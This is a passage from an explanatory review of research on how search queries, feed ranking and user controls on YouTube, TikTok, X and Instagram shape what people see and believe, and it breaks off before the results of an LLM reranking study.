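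*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including nuclear energy, crime and bitcoin, and wrote the search query they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each query leaned. On every topic, queries tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of queries leaned in one direction or the other.

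The correlation was stronger (0.34) when 713 other people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had written their query to confirm what they believed, so most people seem to do this without meaning to.

The researchers then randomly assigned people opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad", and had them search Google. On all six topics, people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their query, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). To test whether the wording of the query alone could cause this, the researchers showed another 251 people the same results but told them the results came from different caffeine queries. Beliefs didn't differ between the groups.

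The results could also change what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose to take home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These differences are larger than would usually occur, because most people don't write such one-sided queries. In another study, 751 people wrote their own queries about caffeine. Some then searched with their own query, and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point in people's ratings before the search predicted an extra 0.64 points afterward among those who used their own query, and 0.55 among those who used the broad one. The broad query therefore weakened the link between people's earlier and later beliefs, but only somewhat. The wording of people's own queries accounted for 0.045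 of the 0.64, or about 7%.

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether a search engine could correct for this. They built one that secretly replaced some people's results with a mixture of views. When 770 people looked up how age affects thinking, those who got the mixture ended up with a more positive view of older people's abilities than those who got the results for their own query, and found the results just as useful and relevant. Asking people beforehand to imagine using the opposite query was less effective, and only roughly halved the gap in beliefs about caffeine.

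A larger change in belief isn't always an improvement. If nearly all the evidence is on one side, an even mixture of views could mislead people. Leung and Urminsky note that broader results can expose some people to more misinformation, and may help less on politically polarised topics, where people resist changing their minds.

Other research suggests that searching doesn't always protect existing beliefs, and that its effect depends on what people find. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, researchers told some people to search to confirm what they were inclined to think. Searching still reduced false beliefs, most of all among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to confirm it. But the first experiment in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that looking up a news story made people more likely to think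 it was true, by 7.2 percentage points for true stories and 5.7 points for false or misleading ones.

The audits of YouTube search couldn't have detected the narrow search effect, because they ran the same queries on every account. Even if YouTube returned identical results to everyone for every query, two people could still see videos with opposite views because they type different queries, and this also happens in a private browsing window.

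On a video platform, the effect could then spread to recommendations through the watch history, as with the Kyrgyz-speaking children who look up Minecraft. Leung and Urminsky tested Google, Bing and ChatGPT but not YouTube, so this step is plausible but untested.

### Hostile posts on X

How hostile a feed is may matter more than which side it takes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election campaign. The study measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people in the other party rather than disagreement about policy.

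The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It flagged posts that contained at least four of them, which made up about 11% of what people normally saw.

The extension did not change the feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

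People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (range 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (range 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that American society takes about three years to change by that much. The ranges are wide, and the true effects could be close to zero. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, which makes it less likely that both effects were due to chance. About 74% of participants didn't notice that the extension had affected their experience, so few were likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

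This doesn't contradict the experiments on the copy of YouTube, because Liu and colleagues changed which side the videos took, not how hostile they were. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that this difference is key, because changing the political balance of what people see often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

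Text posts may also affect people differently from videos. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day and didn't choose them one by one. Liu and colleagues' participants saw at most five videos and, in the first three studies, picked all but the first from a list. A post can consist entirely of an insult, but most of a video about the minimum wage is probably about the minimum wage. A large change was also easier to make on X, where the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. The slanted recommendations switched an average of half a video per participant from one side to the other.

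Some of these differences depend more on the design of the feed than on text. Viewers don't choose each clip on TikTok or YouTube Shorts either, so these feeds could work more like X than like YouTube's list of suggestions. An experiment could easily test this by moving hostile clips up and down a short-video feed, but neither team ran one.

### Experiments lasting weeks or months

The closest test of long exposure on video platforms changed whom people followed, not what the platform recommended. *How social media creators shape mass politics* recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some were assigned progressive creators who mostly talked about politics, some progressive creators who rarely did, and some creators who were almost entirely non-political.

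To make sure people watched, the researchers paid some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator, or 55 to 75 in all. By the election, those following progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those following non-political creators. Part of this gap arose because the non-political group became more conservative. The researchers think this happened because the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media when right-leaning posts were doing especially well. In January, the group following progressive creators was still giving more to liberal causes.

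Months of watching videos can change opinions a little. The effect was strongest among people who felt most connected to the creators and trusted them. That kind of trust is hard to build in 23 minutes, which supports the objection to short experiments. But the videos seem to have been more persuasive for people who didn't already agree with them. A filter bubble mostly shows people things they already agree with, so it may change their opinions less than these creators did.

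Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a reason why many experiments might miss a lasting effect. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks using either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts a person follows.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events, compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. But people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't shift in the opposite direction. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

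The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If a recommender has most of its effect early on, an experiment that switches it off years later will find no effect, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it never had one. Liu and colleagues' experiments could have missed an early effect in the same way, since most of their participants had probably used YouTube for years.

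However, the two groups in the X experiment were different kinds of people. Only about a quarter of users had been on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who avoid algorithmic feeds may still react to them differently for reasons the adjustment didn't cover.

The shift also wasn't caused by a filter bubble. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one, so the algorithm showed them more from the other side. For Republicans and independents, who seem to account for most of the change in opinion, the share was only slightly higher in the algorithmic feed (54.2% against 52.4%). A recommender can therefore move opinions by favouring one side for everyone, without narrowing what people see very much.

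One of the researchers points out in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that these effects are small by the usual standards but appeared after seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. That doesn't mean the effects keep growing with longer use.

The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. It assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from a range of sources. Together, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5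 degrees.

Stray and colleagues' experiment lasted several months, but the change it produced was about the same size as in Piccardi and colleagues' one-week test, or smaller. If the effects had kept adding up, the change should have been much larger. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two teams changed feeds in different ways and the longer experiment couldn't alter what people saw on their phones. But it suggests that the effects fade or level off, as in the 50% row of the table above, not the 99% row. Stray and colleagues also think they measured a stable result, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

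They also cite earlier experiments conducted with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In one, people saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, which is close to a direct test of removing a filter bubble. The change had no effect on polarisation. This is strong evidence that a filter bubble wasn't keeping people polarised from day to day, but the experiment couldn't show whether one had polarised them years earlier.

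### What a decisive test would need

To settle whether narrowed recommendations change opinions, a video platform would have to vary people's recommendations at random for months and measure their opinions. YouTube already tests changes to its recommender on live users, so it could run this experiment. Outside researchers have run more limited experiments. In a field test cited by Liu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues studied more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users and found that nudging people towards more balanced news had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

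A good test would compare at least three groups. One would get the usual recommendations, another would get recommendations matched more closely to their watch history, and a third would get a deliberately broader selection. A fourth group, whose recommendations used watch history but ignored past searches, would show whether searches make any difference. Researchers would need to ask about both policy views and feelings towards the other party, since these can change separately. They would also need to survey people again some months after the experiment to find out how long any effect lasts.

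The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between two groups, about the size that Stray and colleagues found, researchers would need roughly 17,400 people in each group. If answers before and after the experiment had a correlation of 0.8, researchers could adjust for the earlier answers and would need about 6,300 per group. But many people drop out of long studies. Only about 22% of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension answered the last survey. At that rate, even with the adjustment, a comparison of two groups would need more than 57,000 people at the start.

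Researchers would find it hard to justify deliberately narrowing people's feeds if they suspected that this might radicalise some of them. Broadening the feeds of existing users would be safer, but it could miss lasting effects, as switching off X's algorithm did. A platform could avoid both problems by giving half of its new users personalised recommendations from the first day, as it does now, and making the other half wait six months.

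## What happens when users try to change their recommendations

People can remove most videos on an unwanted topic from their YouTube homepage or TikTok feed by repeatedly marking them as unwanted. Clicking once or twice does much less, and many people don't know that the most effective buttons exist. Researchers have tested several of these controls, but nobody seems to have published a test of deleting past searches alone.

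### What YouTube says its controls do

Suppose the user's sore knee has healed and they no longer want recommendations for physiotherapists' videos. The table summarises their options as YouTube describes them on its help pages, including *View, delete or turn watch history on or off*.

| Control | What YouTube says it does |
|---|---|
| Delete a search | The search no longer influences recommendations |
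| Pause search history | YouTube doesn't save new searches to the history |
| Delete a watched video | YouTube won't base future recommendations on it |
| Turn off watch history | New viewing doesn't appear in the history |
| "Not interested" | Helps YouTube work out what to avoid recommending |
| "Don't recommend channel" | Tells YouTube that the person probably didn't enjoy the channel |
| Delete all watch and search history | Lets the person start fresh |

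Deleting the knee query may not be enough to change the recommendations. If the person watched a physiotherapist's video after searching, that video stays in the watch history, which affects the homepage more than searches do. Bulk deletion can remove too much, because when someone selects a week of searches and presses "DELETE", YouTube also deletes that week's watch history. If the person looked up knee pain on Google instead, YouTube directs them to their Google Account activity page to manage that search.

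Turning off watch history has the most drastic effect, because it empties the homepage of recommendations if little earlier viewing remains. TweakTown's *Not seeing recommended videos on YouTube anymore?* reported the empty homepage as a change, so people who turned their history off had previously still got suggestions. Turning it off doesn't help someone who wants to lose the knee videos but keep the bread videos, because it removes both.

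### Removing a topic from the homepage

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested YouTube's controls with 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to half an hour each, about one of four topics: the alt-right, atheism that criticises religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. It then repeated a single action 40 times.

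Some accounts deleted or disliked videos they had watched. Others checked the homepage recommendations for a video from a channel on their topic. If they found one, they pressed "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or opened the video and disliked it. Another group watched neutral news, and a control group only refreshed the homepage. The table shows the share of the top ten homepage recommendations that was about the unwanted topic, averaged over the four topics.

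| Repeated action | Before | After | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed the homepage only | 26.0% | 34.0% | +32% |
| Disliked recommended videos | 30.0% | 20.0% | −30% |
| Watched neutral news | 26.0% | 16.0% | −38% |
| Disliked watched videos | 26.5% | 14.5% | −45% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5% | 18.0% | −49% |
| Deleted watched videos | 26.5% | 7.0% | −77% |
| "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% | −88% |

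"Not interested" worked best, and it and "Don't recommend channel" were the only actions that produced a statistically significant fall for all four topics. For each topic, the researchers tested each action on just five accounts with ten recommendations each, so a single video changes a topic's figure by two percentage points. This makes the order of the actions in the middle of the table uncertain, but the lead of "Not interested" over most of them is too large to dismiss.

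"Don't recommend channel" made the rejected channels almost disappear, but other channels' videos on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. "Not interested" also reduced videos from channels the accounts had never rejected, so it is the better choice for someone tired of a whole subject.

The accounts that deleted watched videos had nearly empty watch histories by the end. This removed every alt-right and left-wing recommendation, but 24% of the atheism accounts' recommendations were still about atheism, mostly from channels whose videos they had just deleted. This seems to conflict with YouTube's statement that it won't base recommendations on deleted videos. The deletions may not have taken full effect yet, because the researchers recorded the homepage as soon as the accounts had finished.

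None of the actions significantly changed the "up next" list. Liu, Wu and Resnick recorded the list beside the same video before and after the actions, which is a fairer test than comparing the lists beside a conspiracy video and a debunking one. But that video was always about the unwanted topic, so the result doesn't show whether unwanted political videos, for example, would still appear beside a cooking lesson.

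### Why Mozilla's results were worse

In an experiment by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* describes how 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension between December 2021 and June 2022. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned the button to send YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none.

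According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended afterwards, and called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. For instance, one person rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended one about the scariest opening scenes. Research assistants assessed about 44,000 pairs. The rates below come from Tubefilter (2022), and the percentages of bad recommendations prevented come from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*.

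| What the button sent | Bad recommendations | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The 39% is a share of video pairs, not of participants as Tubefilter describes it, and the researchers had mostly picked pairs that a computer model scored as likely to be similar. Across all pairs, the model's estimate of the rate without feedback was about 2.3%. The comparison between the groups is still useful, but the 39% does not mean that two fifths of a typical homepage consists of videos the person has rejected.

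The two studies disagree much less once you consider how often each group pressed the button. The automated accounts had up to 40 chances to reject the same topic. The 6,147 volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, probably on several subjects. Suppose each press of "Not interested" removes 5% of the remaining videos on a topic. Two presses would remove about 10%, and 40 would remove 87%. The 5% is made up, but it shows how the same button could look nearly useless in one study and very effective in the other.

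The volunteers also kept using YouTube. If someone rejected one horror video and then watched three more, YouTube had good reason to keep recommending horror. The automated accounts never sent such mixed signals. Mozilla also combined recommendations from the homepage with those from the list beside the current video, and it found that feedback had less effect on that list.

This doesn't explain why "Don't recommend channel" did best in Mozilla's study. The button did best even when the researchers counted only pairs of videos from different channels, so removing a source of similar videos can't be the whole reason. YouTube may treat a single press of it as stronger evidence than a single "Not interested". The button also didn't block channels completely. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%, and Mozilla doubts that people returning to the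 channel could explain all of the remaining ones.

Mozilla's own experiment found that one control prevented 43% of bad recommendations, so its website goes too far when it agrees with people who feel that the controls change nothing. Mozilla also concedes that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a subject permanently. But if people have to reject a subject dozens of times, many understandably give up and decide the button is broken.

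YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez replied that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. This is a serious argument for weak controls, but her description of them doesn't fit well with the audit by Liu, Wu and Resnick, in which persistent use of "Not interested" nearly removed a topic from the homepage.

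### Copied accounts on TikTok

A stronger test compares two accounts with the same history, only one of which uses a control. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (May 2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues copied a TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts. They recorded the data that the phone app sent to TikTok while one account watched and skipped videos, then sent matching data from new accounts that had never played those videos. In a trial with cooking videos, TikTok recommended about as many cooking videos to four copies as to the original, and far fewer to accounts with no history.

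For the main experiment, each of the original accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the chosen topic reached 44.5% of the feed for the cooking and sports betting accounts, and 38% for the fitness accounts. Accounts that skipped everything got 8.5% cooking, 1.5% fitness and 1.5% sports betting.

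The researchers first tested the controls on copies of an account with a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested". The 4.75% share was not statistically distinguishable from the share for accounts with no history.

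They then ran the test five times for each topic. "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, with no clear difference in the other five. These accounts watched each video on the topic before rejecting it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching was the strongest influence on the feed. Watching a video normally brings more like it, so it worked against the button.

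In the last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic after rejecting or skipping it for 200 videos. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which continued to reject or skip them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
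| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse may not be a fault. Someone who starts watching cookery again may have changed their mind, and would be annoyed if their feed didn't change too. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch one betting video in a weak moment and get more of them as a result. Clicking "Not interested" may prevent relapses partly because so few videos on the topic appear afterwards that there is little on it to watch.

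The accounts were far more persistent than most people would be, and they didn't take up a new interest that could have replaced the old one. TikTok also hides "Not interested" in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint people who expect the topic to vanish.

### Deleting only the searches

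Some users blame a particular search for their recommendations. *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025), a study of unwanted videos on TikTok's For You page, has one such complaint as its title. These users may be right, but they can't easily tell whether the search or the videos they watched after it caused the recommendations.

YouTube promises that deleted searches stop influencing recommendations, but no published outside study has tested this. Liu, Wu and Resnick had their accounts delete videos but not search queries. Mozilla's button could remove a video from the watch history but didn't change the search history. Kaplan and colleagues could copy what an account had watched on the For You page, but not its searches or the 25 search results it had watched.

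To test whether deleting searches changes recommendations, researchers could make the same searches and watch the same results on pairs of accounts, then delete the queries from one account in each pair. They would have to delete the queries one at a time, because the bulk option would also remove the watched videos. A small difference between the accounts would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that YouTube had ignored the deletion or that the searches had never mattered much once the results had been watched. Including accounts with no searches would help distinguish these explanations.

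### Asking for videos in words

The older controls mostly let users reject a video after it is recommended. Since 2025, platforms have been adding ways for users to describe what they want. *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* (Keverenge, 2026) reported in September that YouTube was turning an experiment called Custom Feeds into a full feature. Users type a request, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and get a separate feed that matches it.

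By late October, viewers could keep three such feeds, or eight with YouTube Premium (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feeds were available only in English, to signed-in viewers in the United States, and a request expired after 30 days without use. YouTube adds videos watched in a custom feed to the viewer's watch history, so a month of meditation videos may also change the main homepage. A related tool, "Ask for videos any way you like", works only with watch history turned on, according to YouTube, so people who have turned it off to avoid being profiled can't use the tool.

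TikTok lets people block words. In June 2025, it announced a filter that also catches synonyms of those words, and said it would double the limit to 200 words per person (TikTok, 2025).

Meta has published the most detailed results for a control of this kind. On Instagram, people can read a list of their inferred interests, delete the wrong ones and type in new ones. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) report that 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 listed interests as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest (41%) was having viewed such videos without being personally interested. Another 29% of rejections were for passing interests, which would include interest in a knee injury that has since healed.

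On average, 79.6% of the interests a person added led to at least one matching video later the same day. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so the better measure of the effect of typing a request is the 33.5-percentage-point drop in same-day delivery when the researchers switched off all special handling of added interests. They report no comparable overall success rate for removing an interest, but an improved filter made removed interests reappear 11.8% less often than before.

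People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people ask for what they want on reflection but spend more time on what they find hard to resist. The matching videos could also just have been shorter or less well chosen.

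Following such requests too closely can also narrow a person's feed. Guo and colleagues found that promoting every match could flood the recommendations with one topic, so they built a counter that holds an interest back once it has had enough exposure.

Written requests can also ask for variety. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks for respectful posts from a different perspective. The system uses a language model to estimate whether the person would approve of each item given the request, and adds that estimate to the signals the recommender already uses. In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement didn't fall. The group was very small, though, and choosing films is much less contentious than choosing political videos.

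### Whether controls or defaults matter more

The best argument for controls is that only the viewer knows why they watched something. A recommender can't reliably tell whether someone watched a video for a school project or a hobby. Many people would also rather decide for themselves what a balanced mix of videos is than leave that to the platform. The tests also show that some controls work, at least for people who persist.

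The argument for concentrating on defaults is that few people keep trying to change their recommendations. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers by age and gender to represent YouTube users.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
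| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations. Most of them had used "Not interested", so not knowing about the control seems to be a bigger obstacle than being reluctant to use it. Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", the reverse of the audit's result. This may be because it's easier to notice when a channel disappears than when a topic appears less often.

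Only about a third of the Mozilla volunteers who had a prominent button for rejecting videos ever used it, although they had installed the extension to study unwanted recommendations. Still, the button seems to have roughly doubled the amount of feedback, from 37 to 80 submissions per 1,000 videos watched. That difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people submitted so much, but it became significant when Mozilla left out the heaviest users (23 against 50). Platforms therefore partly determine how many people use a control.

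If one viewer in ten persistently used "Not interested" and removed 88% of a topic's videos from their recommendations, average exposure to the topic would fall by 8.8%. Changing the default to cut the topic by 10% for everyone would reduce average exposure slightly more, and would reach people who have never opened the menu. Laws that require platforms to offer a choice of feed would also have a small average effect if few people switched.

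For filter bubbles, defaults probably matter more than controls. Controls help people who dislike their recommendations, but someone in a filter bubble mostly gets videos they like. A committed conservative is more likely to press "Not interested" on a liberal video than on a conservative one. Liu, Wu and Resnick warn that people could use these buttons to shut out opposing views.

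## Changes to ranking and the rules that govern it

A platform can change what people see by ranking videos differently, even if users leave their settings alone. Experiments on YouTube suggest that fairly simple changes can add news to people's recommendations or rank conspiracy videos lower. Whether platforms should make such changes is partly a political question, and governments in Europe have started to get involved.

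### What designers can change

One choice is how much weight to give each part of a person's history. In the earlier example of someone who watches bread videos and searches for knee exercises, watching counted three times as much as searching, and the physiotherapy video had a 20% chance of being next. If the two counted equally, the same history would give that video a 44% chance, ahead of the bread video at 40%.

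Designers also choose how quickly old activity loses influence. If each video counts 10% less than the one watched after it, a video watched 30 videos ago has only 4% of the weight of the latest one. If each counts 1% less, it still has 74% of the weight.

The most important choice in ranking is probably the goal. Suppose a screen has room for two of these four videos, and the viewer has recently watched a lot about a tax protest. The figures are invented.

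| Video | Expected viewing | Chance the viewer later calls it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A "secret plot" behind the tax | 7 minutes | 30% |
| Another protest clip | 6 minutes | 40% |
| An explanation of the tax | 4 minutes | 70% |
| Knee exercises | 3 minutes | 60% |

A recommender that ranks by expected viewing time picks the plot and the protest clip. If it multiplies the two columns together, it picks the explanation (2.8) and the protest clip (2.4). If it ranks by expected viewing time but halves the score of conspiracy videos, it picks the protest clip and the explanation.

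Finally, suppose it ranks by viewing time but reserves one of the two slots for a subject the viewer hasn't watched lately. It then picks the conspiracy video and the knee exercises. Reserving a slot for unfamiliar material, which slowed the narrowing in the two-topic model, broadens the selection here but keeps the conspiracy video. Demoting that video removes it but leaves both slots filled with videos about the tax. So fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other.

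YouTube already combines several of these methods. According to YouTube's *Recommendations*, the company aims to recommend videos that people find satisfying, and it measures satisfaction partly through surveys. It also considers a channel's reputation and quality, and promotes what it regards as high-quality sources on subjects such as news, medicine and personal finance.

### YouTube's 2019 change

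YouTube's best-known demotion dates from January 2019, when it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples included phony miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and YouTube could still recommend them to their channels' subscribers. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos.

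In December 2019, after more than 30 changes to the system, YouTube reported an average 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders couldn't check this figure because YouTube didn't publish a list of the videos or the original viewing time. Without the original viewing time, they also couldn't tell whether the drop amounted to thousands of hours or millions.

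*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked the suggestions beside videos from more than a thousand popular channels. Conspiracy videos became much rarer among these suggestions in spring 2019, then partly recovered, ending up about 40% less common than when YouTube announced the change. This supports YouTube's claim that it had cut such recommendations. But the researchers collected the suggestions without a viewing history, so people who already watched conspiracy videos may have seen a different change.

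YouTube's figure also leaves out subscribers, who may account for most views. In Chen and colleagues' 2020 data, subscribers to extremist channels accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. Suppose borderline videos had the same split after non-subscribers' views fell by 70% and subscribers' views stayed the same. For every 85 views by subscribers, views by non-subscribers would have fallen from 50 to 15. Total views would have fallen from 135 to 100, or by about a quarter.

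### Adding balanced news to people's histories

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tried to promote material instead of demoting it. They couldn't change YouTube's software, so they changed the viewing history it learned from. Their browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab, and YouTube treated them as videos the person had watched.

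The first test used 8,600 sock-puppet accounts, which replayed the viewing histories of 215 Americans. The added videos came from 39 news outlets that the ratings company Ad Fontes Media had judged reliable and not strongly partisan. When the number of added videos equalled 10% of an account's history, news recommendations rose to 1.86 times their earlier level, and at 50% they rose to 3.64 times.

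The researchers then recruited 2,142 Americans who used YouTube more than once a week, and ran a four-week experiment between November 2022 and January 2023. For the first week, the extension only recorded what people saw and watched. For the next two weeks, one randomly chosen group had the extension play a hidden news video every ten minutes while their browsers were open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and a third group saw no change. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough YouTube during the experiment.

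These are the averages for the group with the hidden videos:

| Share that was news | Week 1 (before) | Weeks 2–3 (during) | Week 4 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the unchanged group, news made up 7.7% of recommendations and 3.6% of viewing during weeks 2 and 3. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the hidden videos led people to watch about one more news video on each day they used YouTube. In the week after the videos stopped, the difference was a quarter of a video a day. The banner had no detectable effect, and only 12.7% of those who saw it clicked on its link.

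This is strong evidence that recommendations influence what people watch, because the researchers assigned the groups at random. It also weakens the argument that people see little news on YouTube simply because they don't want it. People with the hidden videos used YouTube on slightly more days than the unchanged group, so the change didn't put them off the site.

Yu and colleagues also found a feedback loop. A one-percentage-point rise in the share of news in a day's recommendations predicted a 0.16-point rise in the share of news in what people watched the next day. A one-point rise in the share of news watched predicted only a 0.02-point rise in the next day's recommendations. They conclude that recommendations drive viewing more than viewing drives recommendations. That may be true from one day to the next, but a day's viewing is a small part of a long watch history, so it should have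 little effect on the next day's recommendations. Months of viewing could have a much larger effect.

The hidden videos also made recommendations less one-sided. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the news and political videos recommended to very conservative participants moved from +0.35 to +0.24. For very liberal participants, it moved from −0.13 to −0.02. The videos participants watched also moved towards the centre, but participants still tended to choose videos closer to their own side than those YouTube recommended. For example, the average slant of the videos very conservative participants watched moved from +0.59 to +0.46.

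An average can move towards the centre without anyone giving up partisan videos. If someone who watches two videos at +0.6 adds a news report at 0, their average falls to +0.4. The extension also had no detectable effect on how much people watched conspiracy channels and others the researchers had listed as problematic.

Watching more news didn't measurably change people's political participation, their ability to judge true and false claims, their hostility towards the other party or their support for democratic norms. Yu and colleagues suggest that two weeks may have been too short. One extra video a day adds at most 14 in that time. Their main test is also weaker than the rest of the experiment because it compared people by how much news they had watched, not by experimental group. People who watch more news may differ in other ways that affect their attitudes.

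### Asking a language model to reorder the list

Playing news in the background can't separate good suggestions from bad ones on the same subject. A language model can use a summary of each video to distinguish a report about a conspiracy theory from a video promoting it. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of using such a model to reorder YouTube's suggestions.

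They used the "up next" lists that bots had recorded while replaying real people's histories in the counterfactual bot experiments. From these lists they built 9,848 overlapping sessions based on the histories of 97 people. Each session had ten watched videos and the 30 suggestions that followed. At least five of the watched videos and at least five of the suggestions were about politics or society.

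Three models reordered the lists: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights anyone can download. In one version, the researchers told each model only to match the person's recent viewing. In the other, they also told it to broaden the range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower.

They scored each list by the chance that a randomly chosen congenial video, meaning one that matches the viewer's politics, ranks above a randomly chosen video that doesn't. For example, if a list of four alternates between the two kinds, starting with a congenial video, the first congenial video ranks above both of the others and the second ranks above one. The congenial video is therefore higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the list scores 0.75. A list in random order scores 0.5 on average, and a score below 0.5 means that the list tends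 to put congenial videos lower. The same method works for any other kind of video.

The results below cover only the 5,965 sessions with right-leaning histories, because the researchers had too few left-leaning ones for reliable estimates. Ranges show the lowest and highest scores among the three models.

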